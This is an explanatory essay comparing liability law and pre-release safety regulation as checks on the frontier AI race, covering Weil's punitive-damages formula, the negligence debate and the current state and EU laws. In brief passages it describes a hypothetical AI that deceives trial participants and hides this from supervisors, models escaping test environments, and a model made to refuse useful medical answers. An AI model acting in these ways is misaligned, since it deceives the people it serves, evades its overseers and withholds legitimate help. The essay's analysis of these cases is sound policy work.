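# Liability law and safety regulation as brakes on the AI race, and why they do not bind governments or militaries

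## The AI race, the two legal tools and the standard safety practices

Liability law and safety regulation are the two main legal tools for making companies take care that their products do not hurt people. Liability law lets an injured person sue for money after the harm, while safety regulation sets conditions that a company must meet beforehand. Courts and agencies have long applied both to cars, medicines and aircraft. More recently, researchers and lawmakers have proposed applying them to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These proposals are meant to protect the public and compensate the injured, but they also have the more ambitious aim of restraining a competition in which each developer cuts safety work or speeds up because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Writers on the subject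 call this competition racing dynamics, or the AI race.

### Why competitors may take more risk than any of them wants

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early account of how the race works. In it, several companies are building similar systems, and each would rather come first than second, and second than third. Safety work takes money, staff and time that could go into speed. If one company trims its testing, it improves its likely place and worsens its rivals' prospects, which gives them a reason to trim their testing too. Once all have done so, the order is roughly what it was before, but every system is more dangerous. All the companies would have preferred that nobody trim testing, but no company could bring that about alone.

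Economists call this a collective action problem. Such problems can benefit the public, as when a price war lowers prices for shoppers, or harm it, as pollution does. An AI race harms the public, like pollution, if it produces systems less safe than either the public or the companies would choose.

The argument assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since a company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they present their analysis as covering the more pessimistic cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies the same argument to the company's own position, saying that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. It also uses the argument to explain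 why it no longer promises certain safeguards regardless of what competitors do, so it is not a neutral source.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The preregistered predictions failed. Players facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent behaved alike, and a taste for risk did not predict who played Unsafe. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of a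 player's choice was the opponent's last move, with Unsafe play more common after the opponent had played Unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. A game with small payments differs from real company decisions, but the pattern is consistent with companies copying each other's shortcuts.

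### How the race differs from an externality

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who have no part in the decision. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. Such a fault can kill pedestrians, who had no part in making or buying the car. Even a carmaker with no competitors would have too little reason to protect them unless the law gave it more.

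Likewise, an AI developer with no rivals would be under no pressure to hurry, but it would still weigh a disaster only by its own losses. The race can also exist without the externality. In the experiment, all the risk fell on the player who took it, and people still often chose Unsafe, even under the 90 per cent ceiling.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model to separate two forces in the AI race. One is the contest for a commercial prize. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any laboratory would wipe out the stakes of them all, so each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "externality" because Gan counts only the costs to rival laboratories. Losses to the public would be additional. Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves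 much less than a rule binding all of them.

A legal tool may address one of these problems but not the other. Making a developer pay its victims acts directly on the externality, but the developer may still worry about being overtaken.

### Where the idea of using law against the race came from

Askell and colleagues observed that companies in most industries have three outside reasons to make safe products: market forces, liability law and regulation. They then asked when competition weakens these incentives, and why it does not wreck safety in every industry. Drug makers, for example, also benefit from being first to market, but they do not generally compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that the three incentives together have raised the "bottom" in a race to the bottom, so that even a firm cutting corners stays at a level of safety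 the public can accept.

AI had little of that floor in 2019. Buyers could not judge how safe a complex model was, and neither regulators nor companies could measure its safety well. Many of the harms would fall on third parties. Companies could also escape strict national rules by moving to a country with weaker ones (regulatory arbitrage). And if AI progress came in sudden leaps, lawsuits might do little, because courts need time to act and a defendant they can enforce a judgment against. In that case, they suggested, measures taken before any harm might work better.

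All three worked at OpenAI, and they wrote mainly about how companies might learn to cooperate. Their own remedy was neither liability law nor safety regulation. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warned that one company's irresponsible practices could have a contagion effect on the others. This was one of their reasons for arguing that the law should not leave safety to the companies.

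### Liability: paying after the harm

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money, as when a cyclist sues a careless driver over a broken leg. It applies to AI without a special statute. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, American tort law already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

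Negligence, the ordinary form of liability, covers harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A shop is negligent if it leaves a spilled drink on the floor all afternoon and a customer slips on it. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine an AI case in which researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a gap in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company might have to pay if a careful developer would have closed the gap.

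Strict liability goes further and applies even when the defendant took every reasonable care. The classic cases are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area. If a tiger escapes and injures someone, its owner must pay damages, however good the fence was. Courts reserve strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, and they seldom add new ones.

Under product liability, a maker or seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product, such as a ladder with a rung that snaps. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mix of strict liability and something close to negligence that varies between American states, though people often call it strict. In 2024, most of the few courts that had considered the question did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object, so it was unclear whether AI models counted as products.

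Under any of these headings, a court normally awards compensation to cover the victim's loss. It may also award punitive damages, which are extra money meant to punish or deter. A carmaker might have to pay them if it knew its brakes were failing and hid the fact.

### Regulation: conditions before the harm

Regulation does not wait for a victim. It comes in several familiar forms:

- A standard lays down how to make or do something, as an electrical code does for the wiring in a house.
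- A testing rule demands proof before sale, as with clinical trials for a new medicine.
- A licence forbids an activity until an official has given permission. A driving licence is the everyday case.
- A reporting duty makes a company tell the authorities what went wrong, as airlines do after two planes pass too close.

The two tools overlap when a company breaks a safety rule. A regulator can fine the company even if nobody was hurt, and if somebody was, the breach also helps the victim in court. Obeying the regulations is usually necessary to escape liability but not enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence and take a similar view of a company that ignores the customs of its own industry. The practices that careful AI companies adopt voluntarily can therefore acquire legal weight before any legislature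 has acted.

### The safety playbook

Those voluntary practices now form a recognisable set, called here the safety playbook. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who is married to a co-founder of Anthropic, used the word "playbook" in 2023 for a collection of measures, each of which would help somewhat even if the others failed. He proposed it in place of a single plan for avoiding an AI catastrophe. His list was broader than today's safety practices and included research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and support for careful AI companies. Two other items, information security and standards backed by monitoring, are central to current practice. Karnofsky hoped that a few companies would adopt a rough voluntary standard and that governments would later copy it.

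Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months (Anthropic, 2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that by August 2024 sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to assess their models for severe risks. California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of these practices into law or official codes.

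The steps run roughly as follows.

1. Risk assessment comes first. Company staff, often with outside specialists, work out how a model could cause serious harm and how capable it would have to be. They turn the answers into thresholds. One of Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

2. The company then tests the model for dangerous abilities. Its testers set the model questions and tasks, while "red teams" play the attacker and try to make it misbehave. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies plan to test during training, before release and afterwards. The results can be frustratingly unclear. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, which is enough to stop the company arguing that the risk is low but not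 enough to show that it is high.

3. If a model crosses a threshold, engineers add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and checks on who may use the model. Promises of this shape are known as if-then commitments.

4. Security staff protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND which judged that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

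5. Outsiders audit the company's work. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Companies usually choose their own reviewers. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the choice.

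6. Company leaders decide on release. They can offer the model to everyone, start with a small group or hold it back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found no established mechanism by which anyone else confirms, before release, that the risk a developer has accepted is acceptable.

7. Incident reporting covers what goes wrong, before release as well as after it. Developers record the case and share it with the public, with other companies or, where the law requires it, with a government office. Anthropic, for instance, has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports.

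How much protection all this gives is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues say the evidence on real-world effectiveness is limited, and cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

The most prominent recent version is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a committee of independent directors. It creates no legal requirements, though Mascellino reports that President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan points out that the accord does not address speed, and concludes that it will not slow the race. That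 conclusion follows almost directly from a model in which laboratories choose only how fast to go, but the accord does leave out speed, and a company can complete every step of the playbook while still racing.

### Who answers to courts and regulators

The standard safety practices are written for companies, and liability law and safety regulation work most readily on them. A court can order a company to pay, and a regulator can fine it or refuse it a licence. But governments compete too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, includes "state-like actors" alongside developers in its definition of competitive dynamics. Bengio and colleagues write that governments increasingly regard AI as economically and strategically important, and that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow it down if it thinks others are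 not adopting them.

The law binds governments less than companies, because a government writes the rules, can exempt its own armed forces from them, and can generally be sued for damages only if it has consented. No common regulator can raise minimum standards across countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but considers this hard to achieve "outside the bounds of the sovereign state". Courts and regulators therefore chiefly constrain companies in their commercial business, and mostly do not constrain governments and their militaries. A company that builds AI for an army falls partly into both groups.

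## The case for making AI developers pay for harm

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law in New York, has developed the fullest proposal for using liability against the dangers of frontier AI. He set it out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and has defended it in several articles since. He starts from the externality that most of the danger from a more capable model falls on outsiders.

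In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagined a company with an even chance of making $100 billion from a model and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, before counting future generations. The bet is bad for the world, but it is still very good for the company because the company cannot lose more than it owns.

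Economists often recommend a tax for this kind of problem, and Weil used to argue for carbon taxes. A carbon tax works because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whoever emits it. But two AI models of the same size can be very unequal in danger, depending on how carefully they were built, so a tax on size would not reflect the risk. Lawsuits are better suited to AI harm than to climate damage, because the victim of an AI system can often find out which system did the harm and who built it, while nobody can trace a flood to one driver's exhaust.

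Weil would make developers strictly liable for harm from frontier models and require them to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous abilities. He would add punitive damages when an accident shows that something far worse could have happened.

### Treating frontier AI like dynamite

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Weil thinks this will often be impossible, because nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he describes a developer that does all the standard testing before releasing a model. A criminal then manipulates the model into running a huge internet scam. The developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the guardrails were weak.

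Courts also tend to ask how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether they should have done it at all. Weil points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, a court might examine how a company tested its model but not whether the company should have waited another year to release it.

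Strict liability would make both questions unnecessary if courts accepted frontier AI as an "abnormally dangerous activity". Under an influential definition in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, such an activity must be uncommon and carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that frontier training is clearly uncommon because it needs so much computing power. He expects the dispute to be over how much risk remains after reasonable care. Henson also favours strict liability in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), arguing that AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do.

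A newer proposal limits strict liability to disasters. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The bill would apply once a frontier model had caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove fault or a defect. The bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto its business customers.

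The bill would help victims of a large accident if the developer could afford to compensate them. For larger accidents, it faces an objection that Weil raised in 2024 to Anthropic's suggestion that companies be held responsible for actual catastrophes. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company long before it had paid everyone. Once bankruptcy is certain, the company has no financial reason to care whether one million or two million people die.

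### Damages for the disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, from accidents small enough for a company to pay for. Suppose a company's models create $1 billion a year in expected harm from unlikely disasters so large that no court could collect the damages. If ten near misses a year reach court, each should carry $100 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. If the victims of each accident had lost $5 million, the company would pay $105 million per case, or $1.05 billion a year, which equals the total expected harm from its models.

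Weil's usual example of a near miss is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Some participants fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the company could not have been confident that a system willing to deceive people would stop at one trial. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, and that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

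The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive award, S, is

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. C_P is the plaintiff's loss, and C_T is all the harm that the company's conduct could be expected to cause and for which damages could be collected. C_P/C_T is the plaintiff's share of the damages for N. The last fraction, E_P/E_A, adjusts that share according to how closely the injury is related to the larger danger. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. E_A is the average of this figure over all the injuries for which damages could be collected. If E_A were 1, the damages for a near miss with an E_P of 0.2 would be $20 million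 instead of $100 million.

The clinical trial example charges the company $2 billion for a near miss as though it had been certain to happen. If the system had only a one-in-ten chance of causing such a case, the company could expect to pay just $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be ten times larger to make up the difference. The formula allows for this because C_T is expected harm, but Weil also suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system has actually done, which would leave out this correction.

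The scheme works only if the measures that prevent small accidents also make large ones less likely. A company facing $100 million awards will look for the cheapest way to prevent the accidents that lead to them. Making its models more honest should also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but if adding a filter that catches the embarrassing cases is cheaper, the company will save money and the larger danger will remain.

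The formula gives some protection against this. Suppose the filter cuts near misses from ten a year to five and leaves N at $1 billion. Each remaining case should then carry $200 million in punitive damages, so the company saves nothing on them. But this works only if juries realise that five near misses now indicate the same risk that ten did before. If the filter prevents every near miss, nobody has grounds to sue, and the company avoids the full $1 billion. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this outcome.

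Liability could also lead companies to hide evidence of danger instead of preventing harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, raises this problem in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company that investigates a danger creates records that plaintiffs can later use to show that it knew, so it may prefer not to look. It might also publish a model's weights, because victims of an attack would then struggle to prove which model the attacker had used, whereas a model run on the company's own servers leaves logs. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would increase the incentive to publish weights, since a company could no longer be found negligent for choosing the riskier form of release. Awards on Weil's scale would presumably increase it further.

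To estimate N, Weil proposes testing whether the model could cause a given disaster and whether it would. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company trained or released the system. Weil calls this a formidable challenge, but notes that any policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least has a real failure to study. His proposal can tolerate inaccurate estimates as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction.

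American law is far from allowing any of this. Courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which are harder to prove than negligence. They have also been reluctant to let punitive damages far exceed compensation, and the ratio in the clinical trial example is 200 to 1. Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to change these rules on their own and that legislation was more likely to. A statute would also warn companies in advance. In principle, the scheme could work without a single award if companies expected to pay for harm and so took care to avoid causing it.

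### Insurance as a second opinion

Damages for risking an AI catastrophe will not deter a company whose leaders think one is impossible. Weil's insurance requirement is meant for such companies. A regulator would estimate the worst harm that a model could do and set the required cover accordingly. The company could release the model only if somebody more cautious agreed to take on the risk, either an insurer selling it an affordable policy or investors putting up the money themselves.

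Weil describes this as a hybrid of liability and regulation. It resembles a licence, but the regulator only has to decide how much harm the model could cause, not whether it is safe enough. The company also has to pay for risk from the day of release, before any accident.

### Why supporters think liability suits a fast-moving field

A safety rule has to say what a company must do. Weil doubts that anyone can write such rules for frontier AI, because even the leading laboratories do not know how to build reliably safe systems, and they know more than Congress or any agency. Strict liability leaves the job of finding the right precautions to the company, which knows more than outsiders and expects to pay for an accident.

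Strict liability may also encourage precautions nobody has thought of yet. A rule can make companies adopt an established practice, and negligence law can punish them for ignoring one, but neither gives them much reason to go further. A strictly liable company can expect to pay less in damages if it takes any measure that makes an accident less likely, whether or not the measure is standard. One such measure is delay. Weil would like a company that sees a small chance of disaster to wait six months for better tools to examine its model. Waiting could be expensive in a race, and he assumes that the damages a company avoids are worth more to it than the lead it gives up.

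Another argument for liability is that a court decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, while a regulator has to decide before release, when little is known about the model. Weil thinks some safety rules would be useful, but he wants any new statute to state that obeying it will not protect a company from being sued.

These advantages depend on companies knowing about the rule and believing it will be applied. Case-by-case litigation is slow, and Weil accepts that judges might not settle the law in time to influence companies, which is another reason he favours early legislation.

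### The dispute over negligence

Ramakrishnan agrees with Weil that AI companies should pay for much of the harm they cause, but he would keep negligence as the main rule. His chief reason is that AI has large benefits for people who are not party to the sale. A developer under strict liability pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, so it may withhold things the public would be better off having.

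One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose, using invented figures, that the answers are worth $1 million to the public, lead to $100,000 of harm through misuse, and earn the developer $20,000. Under strict liability, the developer loses $80,000 by answering, so it makes the model refuse. Under negligence, it can let the model answer, because a court should find that reasonable.

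Weil had replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2024. He wrote that if AI benefits outsiders, governments should pay for those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and that letting companies impose risks on other people is a badly aimed subsidy. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about the medicine, because the developer would take the grant and still lose $80,000 by answering. Only a payment tied to that kind of answer would help, and no government could administer such payments across everything a general-purpose model does.

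Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument on everyday services like this one. The case is harder for rare and extreme dangers, which are Weil's main concern. A legislature could limit strict liability to models with abnormally dangerous abilities, leaving medical advice and computer programming under negligence. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid unaided would fall under strict liability, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated software should, since defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids some of this difficulty by making liability depend mainly on how much harm occurs, which also means it cannot cover near misses.

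The two professors also disagree about when a company can be negligent. In a July 2026 draft, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil argued that negligence "has no purchase" where a model develops dangerous behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because the company had no precaution to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He argues that society tolerates drivers who take the scenic route but does not similarly tolerate companies that release models they cannot control.

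He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something plainly unacceptable, such as urging a user to commit suicide, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Anat Lior of Drexel University similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the software. With such changes, the two rules would often give the same result after an obvious malfunction. They would still differ when a company had taken every reasonable precaution, or when a criminal misused a model that was working as intended.

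Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American judges are unlikely to adopt strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply the abnormal-danger rule to sellers, rather than users, of dangerous things such as guns. He also expects powerful models to spread until developing them no longer counts as uncommon.

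Weil largely accepts the prediction. He told AXRP that judges would probably not treat any kind of software development as abnormally dangerous unless they came to understand the risks differently. But he maintains that they have the power to do so, that frontier AI fits the existing definition, and that applying it would be a much smaller step than his reform of punitive damages. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, since they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. A legislature can still impose strict liability if judges refuse to.

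Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special statutes depending on the use of AI and the kind of harm, rather than choose one approach for every case.

### Shared research and missing warnings

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that even a well-designed liability system would leave some problems unsolved, including the underfunding of safety research. He explains that such research is a public good, because one company's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, and ideas are hard to keep secret. If a technique cost $50 million to develop and saved each of five companies $20 million in expected damages, it would save them $100 million in total, but no single company would pay to develop it. Weil suggests funding such research through prizes, public subsidies and charity. He also says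 that winner-take-all competition may distort companies' decisions in ways that liability does not correct.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes using liability to address the research problem. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, its rivals would have to pay the rest. Each company would then gain from making the others safer, so it would have a reason to share what it had learned. The plan could change companies' behaviour only if courts were likely to find the first company liable.

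The other gap is more serious for Weil's scheme because it affects the dangers the scheme was designed for. If a catastrophe comes without earlier, smaller accidents, courts will have had no near misses for which to award punitive damages. This could happen if a model behaved well until it was capable of doing enormous harm.

Awards for near misses may not be enough if near misses are rare. Suppose a company and its insurer could pay at most $10 billion for any one accident. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the awards could cover a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. With only ten, they could cover $100 billion, and the company would have no reason to care about harm beyond that. Weil uses the same two ratios in *Your AI Breaks It?* and says that with ten, the awards would probably not make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

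Nobody knows the real ratio. Weil wrote in 2024 that he saw no strong reason to expect warnings to be rare, but he told AXRP that he was uncertain how the probabilities of small and large harms were related. If good evidence emerged that warnings were unlikely, he thought governments might need to approve models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

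## The case for safety rules enforced before release

Weil would turn to government approval before release only if disasters seemed likely to come without warning. Van der Merwe and colleagues would start with regulation, and would probably choose it over tort law if they could have only one. They describe tort law's role as important but "subsidiary". It would fill the gap while the United States lacks adequate rules for frontier AI, and would later cover dangers the rules had missed.

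*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out a general way to choose between liability and regulation. Shavell thought that two considerations usually favour liability, which are that companies know more about their risks than regulators do and that liability costs less to run. He thought that regulation is usually better where a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused or might escape a lawsuit. Few dangerous activities fall wholly on one side, so he expected many to need both.

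### Shavell's four points applied to AI

A frontier developer knows more about its model than any official does. This favours liability, as Weil argues, because a badly informed regulator may demand the wrong precautions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that even when his company sets its own safety requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Anthropic can revise its requirements, but a legislature would find it much harder to revise a law.

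Even a well-informed company can misjudge how dangerous its model is. Suppose five companies have built equally dangerous models and each estimates the danger with some error. The company with the lowest estimate has underestimated the risk the most, and it is also the most likely to release its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. The threat of damages does little to restrain such a company, because it does not expect to pay any. Weil's insurance requirement is one answer. Van der Merwe and colleagues prefer to require certain precautions of every company, however safe it thinks its model is.

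A stronger argument for regulation is that AI companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. The American state laws described below define a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A company just above that threshold could cause a disaster costing about twice its annual revenue. Larger companies could pay more, but none could pay for the disasters that worry Weil most.

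A developer might also escape a lawsuit. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If someone uses a model to spread lies before an election, there may be no injured person who can sue. Even a strong case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most cases end in settlements that create no new law. A company trying to release its next model a few months before its rivals may give little thought to a payment that far away.

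Shavell's last point, running costs, normally favors liability, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so inspecting them all would be a small job compared with inspecting every restaurant. The main expense would be hiring people who understand the models. Lack of knowledge is therefore the main obstacle to putting regulation first, and it has greatly influenced the laws that legislatures have passed.

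### How a common rule changes the race

Shavell's four points compare ways to control accidents and do not cover competition between the companies. A race gives regulation a further advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies could each release a model three months sooner by skipping a safety test. If only one skips it, that company takes $200 million of sales from the other. Each company therefore does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does, but if both skip it, neither gains anything and both models are more dangerous.

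If neither company may sell a model until it has passed a safety test, skipping the test no longer wins any sales, and a company that takes it need not fear a rival that didn't. Damages reassure a company about its rival less directly, because it can never be sure how seriously the rival takes the threat of a lawsuit.

A safety rule enforced before release works only if it covers every company that could take the lead. If one serious competitor remains outside it, the others again risk losing $200 million. The regulator also has to be able to detect cheating, and the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from speed. If cheating gains a company $200 million and the regulator catches one cheat in four, the fine has to exceed $800 million.

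A regulator that can stop a release has an easier task, since companies can hardly hide a product they are selling to the public, and stopping the sale removes the gain. Regulators find it much harder to see what a company does with a model before release. Developers use unreleased models to help build the next ones, so a rule that applies only at release can leave much of the race unaffected.

### What the current laws require

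California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. According to the law firm ZwillGen, legislators left out several of the first bill's requirements, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties linked to the cost of computing. The new law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

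New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework to describe, among other things, the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its protection of model weights and its use of outside testers. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This is one of the few duties that cover activity inside the company. Before the Act took effect, lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

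The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires the annual audit that California dropped. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. The auditor must check whether the company has obeyed the law and followed its framework, but does not have to judge whether the models are safe.

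The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its threshold for the most demanding duties is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes that the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of all these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the European rules also cover dangers such as large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

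The table compares the four laws with the steps of the safety playbook.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Risk assessment, testing and safeguards | Company must publish and follow its own plan | Same as California | Same as California | Compulsory |
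| Security | Part of the company's plan | Part of the company's plan | Part of the company's plan | Compulsory |
| Outside audit | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory every year | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Compulsory |
| Decision on release | Company | Company | Company | Company, but the Commission can later have a model restricted or withdrawn |
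| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the four requires a company to get safety approval before releasing a model, and all of them leave military uses largely unregulated.

### How far these laws restrain a race

The state laws require each company to publish a safety framework, but the company writes it and decides how strict to make it, so rivals do not have to meet the same standard. In New York and Illinois, a company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has already given up some unconditional promises, citing competition, and these laws would not prevent another company from doing the same. They do forbid a company to mislead the public about whether it is following its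 framework, so a retreat would at least be visible.

The fines are also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest of the large developers, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation. A court could count several violations, and a breach would help anyone who later sued the company for negligence, but the fine alone would not deter a developer that expected to gain $200 million from speed. The European maximum is much higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, it would be $600 million, three times that gain, but this would still not be enough if the regulator caught only one violator in four.

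Detecting violations is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The organisation campaigns for stronger rules, but its criticism seems fair, and Illinois's audits partly address the same problem.

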